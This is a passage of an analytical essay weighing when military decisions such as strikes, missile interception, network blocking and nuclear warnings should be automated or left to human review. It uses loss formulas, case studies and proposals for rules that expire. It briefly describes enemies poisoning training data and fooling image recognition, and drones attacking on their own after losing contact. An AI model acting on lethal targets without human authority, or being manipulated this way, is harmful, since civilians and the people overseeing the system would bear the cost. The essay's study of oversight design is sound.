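The answer also depends on p, the share of recommendations that are wrong. With good reviewers, review of the planned strike is best when p is between about 2 and 15 per cent. Automation is better below that range, and not acting is better above it. With the poor reviewers in the table, review is not the best option at any value of p. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives a similar three-way rule for decisions about patients, in which software decides the clear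 cases and people review those in the middle. It assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which makes the middle range look wider than it is.

A headquarters that can't review every case also has to choose which ones to review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that a fixed number of reviews is best used on the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each additional review then saves no more than the one before. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), each extra minute on one case makes the others wait longer, so a draft that looks safe enough isn't worth checking. In a targeting headquarters, q therefore rises with the workload, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

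### What the numbers leave out

By these formulas, the planned strike should be automatic once fewer than 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong. Many people would reject that conclusion however reliable the software became. In the formulas, enough military gain can outweigh a civilian's death, whereas the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the gain. Somebody also has to decide that a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed one, and the people living near the building have no say in that decision.

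The comparison also ignores accountability. Two arrangements may have the same expected loss even though only one of them leaves someone who can explain a death and be punished for negligence. Deception makes p unstable, because an enemy who learns how the software works will try to raise it. Escalation makes H hard to estimate, because the harm from shooting down another country's aircraft depends on how that country's government responds.

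Averages also don't show the danger of correlated errors. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about ten will be wrong, and the number will usually lie between 4 and 16. If every recommendation depends on the same database, and a fault in it would make them all wrong, there is a 99 per cent chance of no errors and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. The average is ten in both cases, but 1,000 errors at once could be catastrophic, particularly if the software acts on all the recommendations before anyone sees the first result. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives its own test of when review is worthwhile, and says a practical model may need to include factors such as correlated errors, delays and mistakes that reviewers introduce.

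The comparison can still show when an arrangement fails at its own purpose, such as review that rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often. Beyond such cases, the choice depends on disagreements that better data would only partly resolve.

### Speed and competition

The argument for delegation is strongest when the adversary doesn't wait for human approval. The Cipher Brief's essay on machine-speed warfare argues that software can cut the time needed to observe and interpret an attack to almost nothing, but can't shorten the human decision that follows, so an adversary who lets machines decide will always act sooner. The essay calls approval the worst of both options when the reviewer can't verify the machine's reasoning, because it adds delay without adding safety.

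Its best example, which doesn't involve AI, is Microsoft's use of American "digital escorts". Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access to sensitive systems, so Microsoft paid the escorts to enter code changes on behalf of engineers in China. According to ProPublica, the escorts often didn't understand the changes they were making. The programme satisfied the access rules but gave little protection against a harmful change.

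SecurityWeek reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued for automated response using the hypothetical example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. He said a human operator might not be able to tell what to aim at, whereas an automated response would carry little risk because it would hit something in space that was already attacking.

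Jamming is another argument for autonomy, because a drone that can't reach its operator must either act alone or give up its mission. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to limit autonomous attacks, accepts that lost communications are the strongest operational case for autonomy.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, goes further. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now named, issued an AI strategy memo calling for faster adoption throughout the armed forces. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as writing that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. The US Navy's own strategy repeats this judgment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's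 AI surge is a reckless unviable defense strategy* objects that the memo measures success by how quickly forces adopt new technology rather than how well it works.

The passage Al Majalla quotes is about how fast to learn and adopt, so it doesn't by itself justify removing approval from any particular decision. The best objection to the wider argument is that speed helps only if the action is right and the deadline is real, and planned strikes seldom have a real deadline. The Cipher Brief essay concedes that nobody has yet gathered the evidence needed to trust most autonomous capabilities.

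### A person for each lethal act

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that a person must make the lethal decision in close combat. He led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported the same. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded.

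Ramos thinks that software might have spotted contradictions in the reports and would have welcomed that help, but he wouldn't let it make the decision. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers tell these apart by judging intent and context, while AI compares pixels with learned patterns, and that more data won't close this gap. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in well-ordered airspace.

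Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told WBUR (2026) that a large army of drones raises a question of oversight, because no human soldiers would be deciding whom to shoot. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order. A government with enough obedient drones would need the consent of far fewer people to use force, and more accurate drones would make this danger worse.

Ramos's story also supports his opponents' argument, because he had good soldiers, several sources and full authority, and still made the wrong decision. He immediately told his commander that he was responsible, which no machine could do, but this didn't protect the two Rangers. If software made fewer such mistakes, requiring a person to decide would lead to more deaths. Nobody has shown that software makes fewer of them in close combat. If somebody did, defenders of the rule would have to say how many extra deaths they would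 accept to keep machines from choosing whom to kill.

The rule also needs to define what counts as deciding. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. The group cites research suggesting that people need about 3 seconds to minimally understand a scene, and that their understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds.

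Five seconds is very little time. One of the two studies behind the figure tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, and seeing where the other cars are is easier than judging whether a man is carrying a rifle. The 20 seconds an Israeli officer described for Lavender's targets is four times the proposed minimum. The group writes that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put it at about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired. The group calls time necessary but not sufficient.

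*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes building the requirement into the software. A model's output couldn't trigger force directly, and staff could see which data and rules had shaped it and reject it without disrupting their work. Ambiguous or grave cases would automatically go to a higher level of review. Even with this design, a reviewer with 300 cases to clear may approve them all.

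### Judgment in the design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He argues that last-minute review works worst in the cases where people most want it, because combat decisions are urgent, irreversible and made with little information.

Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to a van of that colour. They can judge it only by cues such as how it moves and what it passes. He argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and if they aren't, a tired soldier's intuition is no safer than the model. He gives a similar answer to the objection that every battle is different, arguing that a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data will probably also be too strange for one person with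 a few seconds to think.

Santoro therefore wants leaders to decide beforehand how many missed threats they would accept to avoid a wrongful attack, and to write this into doctrine and rules of engagement. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as an unexpected pattern of attacks, rather than try to overrule individual decisions.

This argument is persuasive for missile defence, where the crew has no better information than the machine and no time to get any. It is much weaker for a planned strike, which is grave but seldom urgent. Even in the van example, soldiers can often get information that the model lacked by following the van, blocking the road or asking a nearby unit to look inside, rather than trusting either the model or their instincts.

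The argument about novelty also depends on somebody noticing when a case is new. Software can give a high-confidence answer about a scene unlike anything in its training data. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Maven's image recognition, trained on data from the Middle East, was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine when Russia invaded in 2022. Developers then added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. In that case, people could see that the output was poor before anyone relied on it for an attack.

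When judgment is moved into the design, a designer's mistake is also repeated wherever the system is used. The criteria that led Patriot to classify the Tornado as a missile applied to every battery. Operators who watch for such faults need evidence from outside the system, or they can judge its performance only by the data it reports. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Michael Horowitz, the host says the real danger is less killer drones than generals who trust their dashboards too much.

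### Authority that varies with the case

A fourth group would vary the amount of human involvement with the decision. Annett and Giordano want deeper human involvement when the risk is high, more autonomy with safeguards when time is short, and compulsory human checkpoints when an operation crosses a set escalation threshold. The Cipher Brief essay proposes considering whether an action's effects can spread, as well as whether the action can be reversed. Michael says the Pentagon is developing procedures that match the level of autonomy to the risk.

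Critics can object that this principle gives no answer when its parts conflict. Under Annett and Giordano's approach, a missile attack calls for more human involvement because it is high-risk and less because it is urgent. A flexible standard also favours whoever applies it, because a commander who wants to move faster can call a strike time-sensitive, and there may be nobody outside the headquarters who can dispute that.

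Writing the standard down in advance would reduce that freedom. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, grades a task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can check the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has already performed that type of task. A well-defined, easily checked task that the AI has mastered gets tier 4, the most autonomy in its table, if an error would do little harm, but only tier 2 if it would do serious harm. An AI can move up a tier only on evidence from lower tiers, not on strong general abilities. The framework suits ordinary organisations better than warships, because available time isn't among its four inputs.

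Varying authority is the most defensible of the four positions, provided that people set the tests before they have to apply them. It can keep what is right in the other three, because speed matters when the deadline is real, rules matter when nobody can review in time, and human judgement matters when the lawfulness of an attack depends on context.

### Six practical tests

The time available matters only relative to how long a useful check would take. A reviewer who could telephone someone near the building needs ten minutes, not the two seconds it takes to press a button. If there is time for the check before the deadline, urgency is no reason to skip it. Otherwise, the next step is to ask who set the deadline and whether they can move it.

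*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action and not on who approves it. Human approval doesn't make a missile easier to recall, for example. The test should be how hard the action is to undo in practice. The same test should apply to doing nothing, because if a ship doesn't defend itself and is hit, its crew can't undo the hit.

A setting is bounded if people know in advance what the machine may encounter there, and marking an area on a map isn't enough to ensure that. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation which found that operators had directed the drone to the station and that its software had then chosen a specific target, probably propane tanks. Much of the evidence comes from the Ukrainian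 side, from officers and specialists who examined the wreckage. If it is accurate, the area was small, but the operators had sent the drone to a place full of civilians. Requiring them to approve the exact target as well might not have saved anyone.

Error rates should come from tests in similar conditions and cover the reviewers as well as the software. Showing with the usual 95 per cent confidence that a system's error rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 realistic trials without a mistake.

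Exposure to deception depends on what an enemy would gain by triggering the action or preventing it, and how easily they could do so. Researchers have made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit by sticking pieces of tape on the sign. An enemy may also corrupt the training data, in which case the software will pass every test that uses the same data.

Finally, a named person who had the knowledge and authority to change the result should answer for it. For a pre-approved action, this is usually whoever signed the rule, not the operator on duty. Military justice already distinguishes between mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who hid a known fault would then be judged very differently from one who tested carefully and missed it.

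### Four decisions

| | Blocking a network address | Intercepting a missile | Striking a moving vehicle | Issuing a strategic warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a check | Often seconds or minutes | Seconds | Minutes or hours, if a drone can follow it | Minutes to days |
| Can people undo it? | Mostly | No | No | The warning, but perhaps not the reactions to it |
| How bounded is the setting? | One network | Narrow at sea, wider near air routes | Open roads and streets | Another state's forces and intentions |
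| Are error rates known? | Within days, from logs and complaints | From trials, less well from war | Rarely | Not for real attacks |
| Exposure to deception | High | Moderate | High | High |
| Who answers? | Head of network security | Captain | Commander who approves | Official who issues it |
| Best arrangement | Pre-approved, with later review | Pre-approved for a limited time, with a human on the loop | Case-by-case approval | Automatic alert to analysts, who decide whether to warn |

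The main danger in automatically blocking network addresses is that an attacker may forge traffic that appears to come from a supplier, so that the defender's own software cuts the supplier off. A pre-approved rule can exempt vital addresses, block others for an hour at a time, and stop for approval after a set number of blocks. With those limits, waiting for a person to approve each block usually does more harm than an occasional wrong block.

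Missile interception should be automated under prior approval, even though it is irreversible, because failing to intercept is irreversible too and the crew has only seconds to act. Requiring a person to approve each interception would block many more right shots than wrong ones. This holds only while the automated system rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile, which depends on the traffic nearby as much as on the software.

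The deadline for acting against a moving vehicle is often less strict than it seems. If a drone can follow Santoro's van, the force can let software steer the camera, which is reversible, and leave the decision to strike to a person. That gives reviewers more time, but they may still use it badly, as the watchers in Kabul did when they misread a car for eight hours. If the van is about to turn into a crowded market and nobody can identify it first, the default should be to let it go. The case for acting is stronger if the van is speeding towards a checkpoint, because the loss from not acting is much larger. Soldiers there can signal the driver to stop and, if necessary, decide under their rules of engagement whether to fire.

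Strategic warning involves both alerting analysts and telling a president that an attack is coming, and the two need different arrangements. Software can alert analysts to unusual activity at a missile base without human approval, since a false alert takes up perhaps an hour of their time. If a president is wrongly told that an attack is coming, officials can withdraw the warning, but by then aircraft may have taken off, as they did in June 1980, and the other side may have seen them. There is no record of real attacks to test software against, so nobody can show that it should issue that warning by itself. People should issue it after checking the separate sensors, even though this will sometimes delay it.

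### When a rule should expire

A ceasefire can make a sound rule dangerous. Suppose the ship, following its rule, fires at 99 per cent of missiles and mistakes one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile.

| | Missiles | Aircraft | Right shots | Wrong shots | Wrong share of all shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During an attack | 100 | 1,000 | 99 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| After a ceasefire | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

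If a wrong shot and a missed missile each count as a loss of 100, automatically acting on the rule's recommendations after the ceasefire has an expected loss of 91 per recommendation, compared with 9 for never acting on them. The captain should have switched the rule off, but a crew that has just survived an attack may be slow to do so. An expiry time makes switching off, the safer choice, happen without the crew having to act.

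Proposals for meaningful human control contain some of the necessary limits. DiNapoli summarises a 2017 definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross that would restrict a weapon's tasks, target types, environment, operating time and movement, and require human supervision and the ability to intervene. He objects to requiring intervention, because states already use defensive weapons that leave no time for it. If he is right, human control has to depend more on the other restrictions.

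For the ship, an invented set of conditions might look like this:

| What changes | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|
| Four hours pass | It ends unless the captain checks the air traffic and renews it |
| A ceasefire begins or airliners return to the area | It ends at once |
| The identification equipment fails, or two sensors disagree | The crew must approve each shot |
| The system fires more often than planners expected | An officer elsewhere checks the tracks while the protection continues |
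| Engineers change the software | It ends until they have repeated the tests |

The last condition is hardest to apply to software that keeps learning after deployment, because it may change every day. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that certification may become unreliable once such a weapon meets conditions that testers never tried, and that an enemy can manipulate the data it learns from. One answer is to let the software learn only between operations, when engineers can test the new version. The force would then know which version it had approved, though it would adapt less quickly.

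Handing control back to people creates its own dangers, as the Patriot crews with launchers on standby discovered. After a handback, the crew should have to consent to each engagement, as with Patriot's Weapon Safe control. A handback during an engagement may leave an officer a few seconds to understand a situation that the machine has been tracking for a minute. So it is usually better to finish or abort that engagement and hand over before the next.

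People also have to decide what happens if nobody takes over. A planned strike should not go ahead. A blocked address can stay blocked until its hour runs out. To keep the ship from losing its protection during an attack, the system could warn the captain 15 minutes before the rule expires and allow one short extension, which it would record for later review.

A drone that has lost contact with its operator can't hand back control. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten drones without a communications link had found and attacked targets by themselves, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. As a developer, he has an interest in such a story, but the design problem exists whether or not his account is accurate. If drones gain authority to act alone when they lose contact, an enemy can trigger this by jamming them, but if they lose authority to attack,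 jamming disarms them. Where civilians may be present, it is better to risk losing the attack than to let the drone act alone. Over a mapped minefield or an empty stretch of sea, commanders might let it continue for a few minutes against equipment it had already identified, after which it would have to return or ditch.

Renewals need limits too, since a captain who has renewed a rule five times may renew it a sixth time without looking at the radar. After the second renewal, a higher headquarters could take over the decision, using its own picture of the air traffic. If a rule ended because the software changed or made a serious mistake, the crew should return to approving each action where time allows, and engineers should restore the automatic mode only after the system passes new tests in the conditions it now faces.
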